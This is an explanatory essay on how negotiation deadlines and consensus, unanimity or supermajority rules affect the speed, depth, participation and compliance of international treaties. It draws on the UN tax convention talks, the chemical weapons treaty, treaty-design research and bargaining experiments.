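# Do Hard Deadlines and Supermajority Rules Produce Better or Worse International Agreements?

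## How a treaty is made, and where deadlines and voting rules enter

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Treaties can have anywhere from two parties to nearly two hundred, and the large ones usually come out of a conference or committee that meets on and off for years. Early on, the delegates have to consider how long they will negotiate and how many of them must agree before the text is finished.

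Some negotiators think deadlines and majority votes break deadlocks, because without them a state that prefers the status quo can get its way by waiting. Others expect rushed talks to produce texts with little substance, and important states to ignore any text that a majority adopts over their objections.

States argued openly over deadlines and voting rules when UN talks on a tax convention began in February 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), the African Group aimed for consensus but wanted votes available in case of deadlock, so that the talks would stay on schedule. Singapore replied that states would not widely adopt tax rules decided by a simple majority. The United States said it would oppose any outcome, and its delegates left the room. On the last day France, speaking also for four other European states, moved that the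 committee decide by consensus. The motion lost by 98 votes to 42, with ten abstentions.

The committee then settled on a two-thirds majority for the protocols, the side agreements attached to the main treaty. Damiani's *United Nations makes progress on development of universal cooperation convention* reported that the convention itself needs only a simple majority. CESR's *Unpacking the First Organizational Session of the UNTC* welcomed the result, arguing that consensus would have given wealthier nations a veto. Japan dissociated itself from the decision and said it would reconsider its part in the talks.

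### The mandate and the clock

A large treaty normally starts with a mandate, which is an existing body's decision to hold talks. The General Assembly's mandate for the tax committee covers one convention and two protocols, and provides for at least three sessions a year of up to ten working days each. The final texts are due in the first quarter of the Assembly's 82nd session, in late 2027. Three ten-day sessions a year until then would give the committee about ninety days of formal negotiation.

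The force of such a date depends on what happens the day after it. Suppose a legislature has authorised its government to sign a trade agreement up to 30 June. On 1 July the government can no longer sign, and nobody at the negotiating table can change that. This is a hard deadline. A soft deadline is a target that the negotiators can easily move. The tax committee's date looks soft, because the Assembly that set it can set another. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) finds no margin for delay, but missing the date would probably lead to embarrassment and some lost momentum.

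Soft deadlines can still work. Galbraith (2015), in *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law*, traces the treaty banning chemical weapons through all its stages. Talks began in the late 1960s and went on for about two decades with little attention to finishing. In May 1991 President George H.W. Bush called for a target date, and the negotiators gave themselves one more year. The date had no legal effect, yet the final text went to the General Assembly in September 1992. The end of the Cold War surely helped too, so the target date was not the only cause. Galbraith also wonders whether the slow years did some good, since people in bargaining experiments find fewer inventive deals when they feel short of time, and this treaty had an unusually inventive system for checking compliance. She considers the evidence on this unclear.

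### Consensus, unanimity and supermajority

Once they have a mandate, the delegates need rules of procedure. Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty about how states make treaties, supplies a default. In general, adopting a text requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing it up. At an international conference, article 9(2) requires only two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. When states make a treaty inside an international organisation, that organisation's own rules apply. The tax committee could therefore have a threshold below two-thirds for its main text, because it works under the General Assembly, whose committees decide by simple majority.

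Delegates may therefore argue about voting rules before they have any proposals to vote on. This argument took up much of the tax committee's first four days, and the climate talks went on for decades without adopting a voting rule.

Three ways of adopting a text are easy to confuse. Suppose ten states have a finished draft. Seven like it, two have doubts and would abstain in a vote, and one is against it.

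- Under unanimity the draft fails. It would fail even if the opponent changed its mind, because every state must say yes and two will not.
- Under consensus nobody votes. The chair asks whether any state formally objects. If the opponent decides that the quarrel is not worth having and stays silent, the text goes through, although three of the ten do not like it. If the opponent objects, there is no consensus.
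- Under a two-thirds supermajority the opponent loses. In UN practice an abstaining state does not count as voting, so the draft has seven votes out of eight.

Because abstentions are not counted, a draft can win a two-thirds majority without the support of two-thirds of the states. If four states had voted yes, two had voted no and four had abstained, the draft would have passed by exactly two-thirds with the support of four of the ten states.

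Under consensus, states can stay silent even when they are quite unhappy with a text. France, for example, let a draft convention on bills of exchange go forward by consensus while stating for the record that its shortcomings would deter states from joining, according to a paper on working methods by the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007). Much also depends on the chair, who judges whether consensus exists, partly by the sense of the meeting, under the definition on InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties.

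Whether one state can block an agreement depends on what the rules allow when consensus fails. Most UN bodies seek consensus by custom but can vote if they don't reach it. According to the United Nations explainer *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, there is no consensus if 192 states accept a text and one asks for a vote. But that state has only forced a vote, which it will presumably lose. It has a veto only where the rules require consensus. UN lawyers have described such rules as rare, and UNCITRAL's secretariat repeated the standard complaint that they let any one participant "hold the others to ransom". A body that can vote can still do so rarely. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to seek consensus and vote if that failed, and by 2007 it had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its offices to Vienna.

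Under the tax committee's rule for protocols, delegates must exhaust every effort to reach consensus, "while taking into account the available timeframe", before they can vote. The chair, on the advice of the committee's officers, tells them when they have done so. As the deadline approaches, it will become easier to argue that the time for consensus has run out.

### Drafting in the shadow of a vote

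A voting rule can change a treaty's text long before anyone votes. In August 2026 the official leading work on the first tax protocol, which deals with services sold across borders, reminded delegates that a majority would decide if consensus failed. IISD reported that some European delegates responded by asking for optional provisions, so that each country could choose which parts of the protocol would apply to which of its existing tax treaties. The prospect of losing a vote was enough to make them look for ways to opt out. If they succeed, the protocol may attract more members but require less of each.

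Drafters can also deal with a dispute by deleting the disputed text. The two-week sixth round of the tax talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, reports in the running log on its *UN tax convention* (2026) page that the new draft no longer defines illicit financial flows. States had disagreed for some time about whether the term includes aggressive tax avoidance, so the deadline may not have caused the deletion. Where a voting rule applies, the majority can instead keep the definition and outvote the objectors.

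### Adopting a text and being bound by it

A majority can adopt a treaty's text over other states' objections, but the treaty normally binds a state only if that state ratifies it, or formally consents, usually after approval at home. In *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, Meyer (2014) treats adoption as a step in which a group of states must approve the draft before any of them can consent to it, and which does not itself bind any state. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent.

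The 98 states that won the procedural vote in New York could, if they stayed together, adopt a tax convention against the wishes of the other 42. The strongest argument for consensus is that those 42 could then decline to ratify it. How much the majority gained would depend on which states stayed out and whether the rules could work without them.

The same fact also gives supporters of majority voting an argument, because consensus lets a state weaken a treaty that it has no intention of joining. Meyer's example is the 2010 conference in Kampala, where members of the International Criminal Court added the crime of aggression to its founding treaty. In practice, the change needed everyone's agreement. States that preferred a weaker text obtained concessions, although Meyer judges that some of them were never likely to ratify. Outside a standing body, the other states could have gone ahead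 without them, but such a body cannot simply exclude a member from its decisions.

Meyer nonetheless sees a reason for states to accept this. Suppose a developing country accepts stricter patent rules now in return for cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies, which are to be negotiated later. The power to block the later agreement gives it a formal way to enforce that promise, which it would lack if the two deals were separate treaties. This power makes states more willing to make concessions now, but it risks paralyzing the whole institution.

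### From signature to entry into force

After adoption, a treaty opens for signature. For most large treaties, signing signals an intention to ratify. Until the state ratifies or makes clear that it will not join, it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Many treaties close for signature on a fixed date, but missing the date often has little effect, because a state can usually join later by a single act called accession. Even so, a nearly symbolic deadline can prompt a few governments to sign. Galbraith counted eleven states that signed the chemical weapons treaty after its first year, four of them in the last month available.

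Time saved by rushing at the conference can be lost during ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), there is generally no time limit for ratifying a treaty that a state has signed. Delegates can work through the night to meet a deadline for the text and then wait years for parliaments to approve it. For example, the conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

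A treaty's entry into force is when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. The date can act as a deadline for states that have not yet ratified. The chemical weapons treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Once that ratification came, the date was fixed at 29 April 1997, and the US Senate could not change it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate what the United States would lose by being late, including a seat on the treaty's executive council and business for American chemical firms. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day.

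Galbraith found Albright's list exaggerated. The council seat was a real loss, though the actual deadline for it was probably a week or so later. The trade restrictions would at first have covered chemicals used almost entirely for weapons, which American firms were presumably not exporting. Galbraith concludes that the date worked largely because it let supporters present delay as a loss, but allows that it may only have been a sensible point around which to organise. Such a date does not always work. The Law of the Sea Convention entered into force in November 1994, around the end of a congressional session, and made no headway in the Senate then.

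A treaty can also set deadlines for carrying out its requirements, but a legally binding deadline can have little practical effect. The chemical weapons treaty gave its original members ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible five-year extension to April 2012. The United States had pressed for these limits. Long before 2012, its officials knew the country would miss the final deadline, and they chose to break the treaty rather than speed up the work or seek an amendment. They judged that the other parties would tolerate the breach as long as destruction visibly continued. When the deadline passed, the United States was clearly in violation, but little changed in practice.

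The number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force is also a kind of voting rule, and negotiators can make it as strict as they like. If the treaty doesn't specify how it enters into force, every negotiating state must consent first. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of those states can keep it from entering into force, however large the majority that adopted it. The United Nations handbook also gives examples of deadlines that lower the threshold. Under the tropical timber agreement of 2006, twelve producing and ten consuming countries, with set shares of votes and trade, could bring it fully into force on 1 February 2008. If that condition wasn't met, ten producing and seven consuming countries with smaller shares could bring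 it into force provisionally.

### Changing a treaty, and the decisions that bind everyone

States that want to amend a treaty in force go through much of this again. They adopt the change, often by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, and then each state ratifies or accepts it separately. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, so two versions of the same treaty can be in force at the same time. Some treaties avoid this by making an amendment binding on all parties once enough of them have accepted it.

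A few treaties allow a collective decision to bind even the members that voted against it, without their further consent. Meyer describes such powers as relatively rare. His examples are the UN Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and the technical adjustments that parties can make under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A state consents to these powers in advance when it joins the treaty, accepting that it may later lose a vote and have to comply.

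## How to judge whether an agreement is better or worse

People who call a treaty a success may mean that the talks finished on time, that nearly every country joined, that the members keep their promises, or that the pollution or arms race in question has slowed. A deadline or a voting rule can improve one of these results and worsen another. Six measures cover most of what people have in mind:

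- Speed: the time from the mandate until states change what they do, and not just until they adopt a text.
- Depth: how far the agreement requires states to change what they would have done without it.
- Participation: which states join, and how much of the problem they account for.
- Compliance: whether the members do what they promised.
- Durability: how long the members and their obligations stay in place.
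- Effect on the problem: how much less harm there is than there would have been without the treaty.

States make treaties to address a problem, but a treaty's effect on that problem is hard to observe. Counts of signatures or breaches are tempting substitutes because anyone can look them up.

### Why full membership and good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young found that states generally keep their treaties, even with little threat of punishment. They attributed most breaches to vague texts, weak administrations, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but thought it showed mainly that states choose treaties they can easily keep.

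They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Some treaties are easy to comply with because their obligations are shallow. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, limited missile launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, much as both sides were already planning. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

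Downs and colleagues explain the link between depth and enforcement with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will then abandon the deal for some number of rounds. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. In their numerical example, a threat to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

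The history of oil pollution from tankers fits this account. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied, even though the tanks were expensive. Ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But a missing tank is also much easier to spot than a discharge at sea, so the penalty probably doesn't fully explain why owners complied.

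Downs and colleagues chose such cases as counterexamples and did not present them as typical. They conceded that some deep agreements have had little enforcement. Depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the state of affairs at signing or the trend before it, but call both estimates crude. For example, the START treaty cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40%, but the Soviet Union collapsed around the same time, so nobody can say how many of those warheads would have remained without the treaty.

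Poor compliance can also be a misleading sign of a bad agreement. The United States broke the chemical weapons treaty when it missed the 2012 deadline, but it kept destroying its stockpile. If the treaty had only asked members to report their stockpiles, they might all have complied without destroying any weapons.

### The least willing state

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, proposed a "law of the least ambitious programme" in 1980. If every significant party must agree to a measure, and the parties do not trade it against anything else, they will do no more together than the most reluctant party will accept. Suppose ten states are negotiating a common cut in emissions, and nine would accept 30% but one will go no further than 5%. A unanimity rule would limit the common cut to 5%.

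*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) sets out the law's three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, states choose by the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal later added that a state has a real veto only if the others cannot do without that state. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, entered into force without the United States.

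The first assumption holds more often in practice than in the formal rules. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental agreements in which the formal rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but states used one or the other in 79%.

The law also assumes that if the talks fail, each state goes its own way. But inside an existing institution, failure usually leaves the current rules in place, and a veto then protects those rules whether they are weak or strong. In 1996–97 the British government proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice. The proposal would have reduced cooperation, and it failed because every member state had to agree.

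Treaty designers can change what happens when members fail to agree. Downs and colleagues describe how, under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block the panel's ruling. Since the creation of the World Trade Organization, a ruling stands unless all the members agree to reject it. The rule still refers to consensus, but the losing country can no longer use it to block a ruling.

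Even the order of voting can matter. Suppose two states would both accept either a strong or a weak proposal rather than have no agreement. If they vote on the strong one first, the less ambitious state can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the weak one. If they vote on the weak one first, the more ambitious state can veto it to get the strong one. Hovi and Sprinz point out that such vetoes work only if neither state can credibly make a final offer.

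### Paying, trading and starting small

States that want a stronger agreement can compensate a reluctant state for accepting it, or compensate that state's allies. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least willing member. Other members compensated the governments that had been siding with Britain. This left Britain isolated, and it gave way.

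Linking issues works in a similar way. Underdal's law applies to a measure that states consider separately, but in a package deal a state can accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. Meyer's example is stricter patent rules in exchange for cuts in farm subsidies. Linking issues helps only if the reluctant state wants something that the others are willing to give.

Another response is to leave the reluctant states out. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, accepts Underdal's pessimism and proposes limiting the main climate agreements to the countries that matter most. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that an organisation that starts with only the keenest states and admits others over time ends up with deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody.

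Suppose eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would tolerate the most. If all eleven join and choose a common limit by simple majority, they adopt the sixth state's preferred limit, because that state is in the middle. If only the first five join, they adopt the third state's preferred limit, which is stricter. A supermajority rule can then protect that limit as the group grows. If two laxer states join the five founders, they need the votes of three founders to loosen the limit under a two-thirds rule, but only two under a simple majority.

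Many international organisations have started small and grown, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom note in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. The European Community, for example, began with six members, but they were also unusually willing to integrate. It is hard to separate the benefit of starting small from the benefit of starting with states that already agreed.

### Different duties for different states

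Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the case for small groups to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Many treaties do not require this. The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country its own target, and under the Paris Agreement on climate each state writes its own pledge.

Gilligan modelled a negotiation in which the proposer can offer each state different terms. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5, with the fifth still emitting 2. If the fifth joins on easier terms, it cuts only to 1.34, but the proposer can offer that cut to the others in exchange for larger cuts of their own. The total then falls to about 2.2, so the treaty with more members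 also achieves deeper cuts overall.

The fifth state would be happiest outside the treaty, enjoying the others' cuts while making none of its own. It joins because Gilligan assumes that if any invited state refuses, nobody gets a treaty in that round. In his model, unanimity stops the reluctant state from free-riding but also lets it hold out for easier terms. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties seldom require every relevant state to ratify. The model also cannot show how long such a deal would take, because its negotiators know exactly what the others want and agree in the first round.

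The history of large agreements partly supports him. The world trade regime began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time, and its founders did not try to keep out protectionist countries. Chacha and Nussipov offer a possible reconciliation in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They argue that large groups make shallower trade deals at first, because their members want different things, but they expect this trade-off to be absent from follow-up agreements.

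### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to all countries. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. They also recorded from the texts whether each treaty had certain features, most of which they took as signs of depth. The table shows the estimated difference in ratifications associated with each feature, holding the others constant.

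| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Aid for any member | +79% | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to water down a treaty to gain members. They also found no significant preference among states for treaties whose governing bodies decide by unanimity, although one would expect such a preference if governments fear being outvoted. This second finding applies to decisions made under a treaty already in force, not to the adoption of the original text.

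The results on aid are encouraging, but they probably overstate how much aid increases membership. Negotiators are most likely to offer aid when they want developing countries to join, so many of these treaties would have attracted many members anyway. The results on monitoring and enforcement may only mean that the provisions were too weak to worry anyone, which Bernauer and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

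A bigger difficulty is that a treaty can have numerical targets without being deep. SALT II set many precise numbers but required little change, while a treaty with no numbers could ban a whole industry. Bernauer and colleagues measured only what states agreed to on paper, which *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade regime, separates from how much cooperation actually follows.

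Later research has not settled the matter. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey accepted for publication in 2022, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa conclude that stricter agreements deter states from joining, but that aid and minimum-participation rules can help. One study they review, of 55 agreements, found that those with precise targets had more ratifications, the opposite of the result in the table. In an earlier draft of their own paper, Bernauer and colleagues had found that specific obligations made only a minor, statistically insignificant difference. The evidence is therefore too weak to support a fixed rule for how much membership changes with depth.

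### Weighing depth against participation

When each state's contribution simply adds to the total, treaties can be compared by multiplying the share of emissions each one covers by the cut it achieves. If Treaty A covers countries with 95% of the world's emissions and makes each emit 10% less than it otherwise would, world emissions fall by 9.5%. If Treaty B covers only 60% but makes each country emit 40% less, they fall by 24%. Treaty B therefore reduces emissions by more than twice as much, despite its narrower coverage.

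B could lose some of its advantage if factories move to countries outside the treaty, or if fuel that members no longer buy becomes cheaper elsewhere. B stays ahead until outsiders offset 14.5 of its 24 points, or about 60% of its cut, which would require them to increase their own emissions by more than a third. B can also withstand fairly poor compliance. If its members carried out only half of what they promised, they would still deliver 12 points.

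The same arithmetic shows roughly how long a delay is justified to get a better treaty. Over twenty years, if the harm builds up evenly, Treaty A delivers 190 points if it starts at once. Treaty B delivers 360 even if it starts five years late, and it could start about twelve years late and still match A. On these numbers, a deadline that produced A now instead of B in five years would be a mistake. But if B collapsed seven years after it started, it would deliver only 168 points, and A would be the better choice.

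The calculation holds only if A and B produce real cuts. If A's members would have emitted 10% less anyway, for example because of cheaper technology, A achieves nothing, however many states have joined it. Negotiators can also sacrifice depth to attract members. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, argues in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that governments diluted the Kyoto Protocol to win participation and still failed to give key countries a reason to join.

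### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

For some problems, countries' contributions do not add up in this way. An island protected by a ring of dykes floods at the lowest one, however high the others are. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* contrasts climate change with polio. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much to the climate, but the world cannot eradicate polio while the disease survives in a single country.

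For such a problem, Treaty B's 60% could be worth almost nothing. Adopting the text by majority vote would not help, because the one state that matters could still decline to ratify it. Consensus does not solve this either, because a text weak enough to satisfy that state may not restrain it.

The weakest link may also be a country that is willing to act but unable to. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) notes that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and needed help from others. That help was hard to raise, even though the global benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs. A voting rule makes little difference in such a case, but a fund to pay for vaccination may help a great deal.

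Many dangers lie somewhere between emissions and polio, because one state could cause the whole harm but probably won't. Suppose each of ten states independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in the next decade. The chance of at least one disaster is about 65%. A strict treaty that removes the risk from six of them lowers this to 34%. A shallow treaty that all ten join, cutting each state's risk from 10% to 9%, lowers it only to 61%. The smaller, stricter treaty is still much better here. That changes if one of the outsiders is almost certain to cause the disaster, or if the members' restraint gives the outsiders more reason to take risks.

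### Why raw comparisons of deadlines and votes can mislead

Comparing negotiations that had deadlines with those that didn't is not a reliable way to tell whether deadlines work, because governments don't set deadlines at random. They may set one because talks have stalled, or because a deal is already close, as may have happened with the chemical weapons treaty when the Cold War was ending.

A made-up example shows how badly this can distort the results. Imagine fifty easy negotiations and fifty hard ones. A deadline raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% in the easy ones and from 20% to 30% in the hard ones, so it helps in both groups. Now suppose governments set deadlines in ten of the easy negotiations and forty of the hard ones. On average, 21 of the fifty negotiations with deadlines would succeed, compared with 34 of the fifty without. Comparing only these totals would suggest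 that deadlines do harm.

In bodies that try for consensus first, delegates vote mainly on texts that some states already oppose. If fewer states later join those treaties, the earlier opposition may have caused both the vote and the poor ratification. Talks that collapse also leave no treaty to study, so Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that the hardest problems were missing from their data. They also thought that negotiators might have weakened some texts in advance to attract members, in which case the study's figures would understate how much strict obligations deter states.

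Comparing a single dispute before and after the rules change helps show their effect. In the late 1980s, European governments were deadlocked over exhaust standards for small cars while they needed unanimity. Once a majority could decide, they agreed on a strict standard that in practice required catalytic converters. The opponents and the subject were largely the same, so this is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated treaties, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also contributed. Laboratory experiments allow more control, because researchers can randomly assign different voting rules to similar groups and see which coalitions form, but the players are not governments and can't refuse to ratify.

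## Whether to set a deadline at all

In a typical bargaining experiment, two people have to divide a sum of money within a fixed time. Many of the pairs who reach a deal do so in the last few seconds. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker examined this deadline effect in 1988 and found that it varied less with the details of the experiment than other bargaining results did. Outside the laboratory, too, unions and employers often settle just before the old contract runs out. In one sample of lawsuits, 70% settled in the thirty days before the trial, and 13% on the day itself.

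These late deals do not show that deadlines help. A pair that settled in the last minute of a ten-minute negotiation might have done just as well with a five-minute limit, or found a better deal with twenty minutes. A treaty designer needs to know how many agreements a deadline produces or prevents, and how it changes the content of those that are reached.

### How a time limit can help or hurt

Suppose two states can share a gain of 100 if they sign a treaty, and get nothing if they don't. State A offers State B 40. With no time limit, B can refuse and still take the 40 next month. If B loses only 1 from a month's delay and thinks there is a one in ten chance that A will raise its offer to 55, B expects to gain 1.5 by waiting and lose 1. So B waits, and A may well be waiting for similar reasons.

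Now suppose the authority to sign lapses at midnight. If B refuses the last offer, it gives up 40 for a small chance of 55, so B no longer gains by waiting. A's claim that 40 is its final offer also becomes believable, because A has no time to make another. A can also concede more safely than it could earlier, when B might have treated any concession as a starting point for further demands. Galbraith cites an experiment in which people timed their offers so late that the other side could only say yes or no, although they exploited this less than economic theory predicts.

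But each state can expect the other to be most generous just before the deadline, so neither wants to concede early. They may then misjudge how far the other will go, or run out of time. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) describes an earlier model in which offers take an unpredictable time to arrive. In this model, bargainers reject early offers and run a growing risk of missing the deadline as it approaches.

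Optimism about who will make the last offer gives states another reason to wait. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units of gain, and whichever makes the last offer before midnight can keep nearly all of it. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of making that offer, each expects about 70 from waiting, so no earlier deal can satisfy both. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, deadline effect and stochastic deadlines*, explains the deadline effect this way. He also shows that the effect disappears if nobody knows exactly when the deadline will fall and the parties can make offers very often. A party that rejects an offer will then probably have time to make its own, so neither gains much power from having the last offer. A conference can hardly keep its closing date secret, but some deadlines are uncertain, such as the fall of a government that wants the treaty.

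### An experiment with three time limits

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 measured how often a short time limit prevents a deal. Researchers paired 360 students at random and asked them to imagine that they headed two departments of a company. Each student took a fifty-question general knowledge quiz, and each pair learned which of them had done better. According to the instructions, the better performer had previously received 14,000 points of a 21,000-point salary budget, and the other 7,000. A die roll then either cut the budget to 15,000 points or raised it to 27,000. The two students had to agree on a new split by exchanging offers and messages on a screen. If they failed to agree in time, neither got any of the budget.

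The story gave each of them a respectable claim, since the better performer could appeal to the old division of two-thirds to one-third, and the other could ask for equal shares because the quiz had not affected the size of the new budget. On average, the better performers opened by asking for 69% of the budget, and their partners by offering them 50%.

| Time limit | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree | Better performer's average share when they agreed |
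|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89 | 4.5% | 59% |
| 90 seconds | 70 | 31.4% | 60% |
| 45 seconds | 21 | 38.1% | 62% |

Cutting the time from ten minutes to ninety seconds raised the failure rate sevenfold and barely changed the average terms. The students with ninety seconds still had time to bargain, exchanging about five proposals per pair, compared with between eleven and twelve in the ten-minute sessions. Pairs in both groups started about equally far apart, and those that reached a deal gave up about the same amount of ground. But half of the deals under the ninety-second limit came in the last five seconds, compared with 31% under the ten-minute limit. It seems that pairs in both groups had a similar gap to close, and many of the hurried ones ran out of time.

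Equal splits became slightly less likely under the ninety-second limit, which may matter for treaties. The researchers thought people with little time might lean towards an existing precedent, which would favour whoever gains from it. They treated this as tentative because splits that exactly matched the precedent did not become reliably more common.

Whether the shorter limit is better depends on how much value is lost by waiting. Suppose a prompt deal is worth 100 and failure is worth nothing. Under the ninety-second limit 68.6% of pairs agree, so the expected value is 68.6. Under the ten-minute limit 95.5% agree, so the expected value would be 95.5 if waiting destroyed none of the deal's value. A loss of about 28% would reduce that to roughly 68.6, so the shorter limit is better only if waiting would destroy more than 28%. A treaty that lost 5% of its remaining value with each year of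 delay would take about six and a half years to lose that much.

Governments will not fail at the same rates as these students, so this calculation only shows what a designer would have to estimate. The students also faced an unusually harsh penalty because they could not resume talks after a failure, whereas states often can. If a failed pair could later recover half of the deal's value, the break-even loss would fall from 28% to about 14%. A deadline that ends the talks for good therefore needs a much stronger justification than one that ends a single round.

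Experience may also matter. The students bargained only once, and the researchers suspected that some had underestimated how long they would need. In a simpler experiment by Sutter and colleagues in 2003, people had to accept or reject a single offer. They rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure and 20% without it, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly. Career diplomats have negotiated under many deadlines, so they may pace themselves better than the students did.

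### Why other experiments favour time pressure

The Bilkent result conflicts with much of the earlier research. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies and found that negotiators under high time pressure conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to agree.

The findings may conflict partly because researchers define time pressure differently. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a business-school guide, distinguishes a deadline from a running cost, such as the wages and profits that both sides lose on each day of a strike. A running cost rewards people for settling early, while a deadline only requires them to settle in time. Stuhlmacher and colleagues combined several forms of time pressure, so their average may not describe deadlines alone.

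They also found that the effect of time pressure depended heavily on circumstances. It changed negotiators' behaviour less when the negotiation was complex, or when the opponent was inflexible and used tough tactics. It did less to promote cooperation when negotiators had incentives to perform well. A large treaty is complex, some of the parties are usually stubborn, and the stakes are high, which suggests that a deadline will soften delegates less than it softens the average person in a laboratory. These findings concern how people bargain, though, and do not directly show when a deadline will cause talks to fail.

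In the Bilkent experiment, the shorter limit seemed to do more harm to pairs whose first proposals were far apart, although the evidence was not conclusive. This is plausible because a wider gap takes more exchanges to close. If each exchange of offers closes four points of the gap, a pair that starts ten points apart needs three exchanges and a pair that starts thirty points apart needs eight. A limit that leaves time for five exchanges is long enough for the first pair but makes a deal impossible for the second.

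Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, found that high time pressure caused failures and poor outcomes only among negotiators who cared mainly about their own results. So a deadline may be fairly safe for states that already share a goal and only have to settle the details.

More time is not always better, either. In an experiment where the two sides had unequal fallback positions and a fixed number of attempts to agree, negotiators given more attempts failed to agree more often, because they conceded less. *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (Harinck and De Dreu, 2004) found that people got stuck early on more often under low time pressure than under high. But getting stuck could help, because they then tried harder to find a deal that served both sides. Talks that stall in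 their first year therefore do not necessarily need a deadline.

### What time pressure does to the content of a deal

In a package deal, both sides can gain by trading one issue for another. A state that cares mostly about strict inspections can get them by accepting a slow timetable from a state that cares mostly about timing. But they can find this trade only if each learns what the other values.

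De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, found that people under time pressure think less systematically and rely more on stereotypes about their opponents. One of the experiments separated feeling rushed from actually being short of time. As Galbraith describes it, two groups had the same amount of time to negotiate, but the researcher told one group that this was more than enough and the other that it would be tight. Pairs who were told it would be tight were significantly less likely to find deals that increased the total gain.

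A conference chair could therefore do harm just by constantly reminding delegates of the deadline. But Galbraith doubts that anyone can say how strongly this applies when the deadline is distant. People with twenty minutes left may close their minds in a way that delegates with two years left do not. The danger is probably greatest in the final days, when delegates are also trading the hardest issues.

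### Whether to reveal a deadline

A government sometimes has a deadline that the other parties do not know about. For instance, its leader may want a deal before an election. Negotiators commonly assume they should hide such a deadline because the other side could exploit their hurry.

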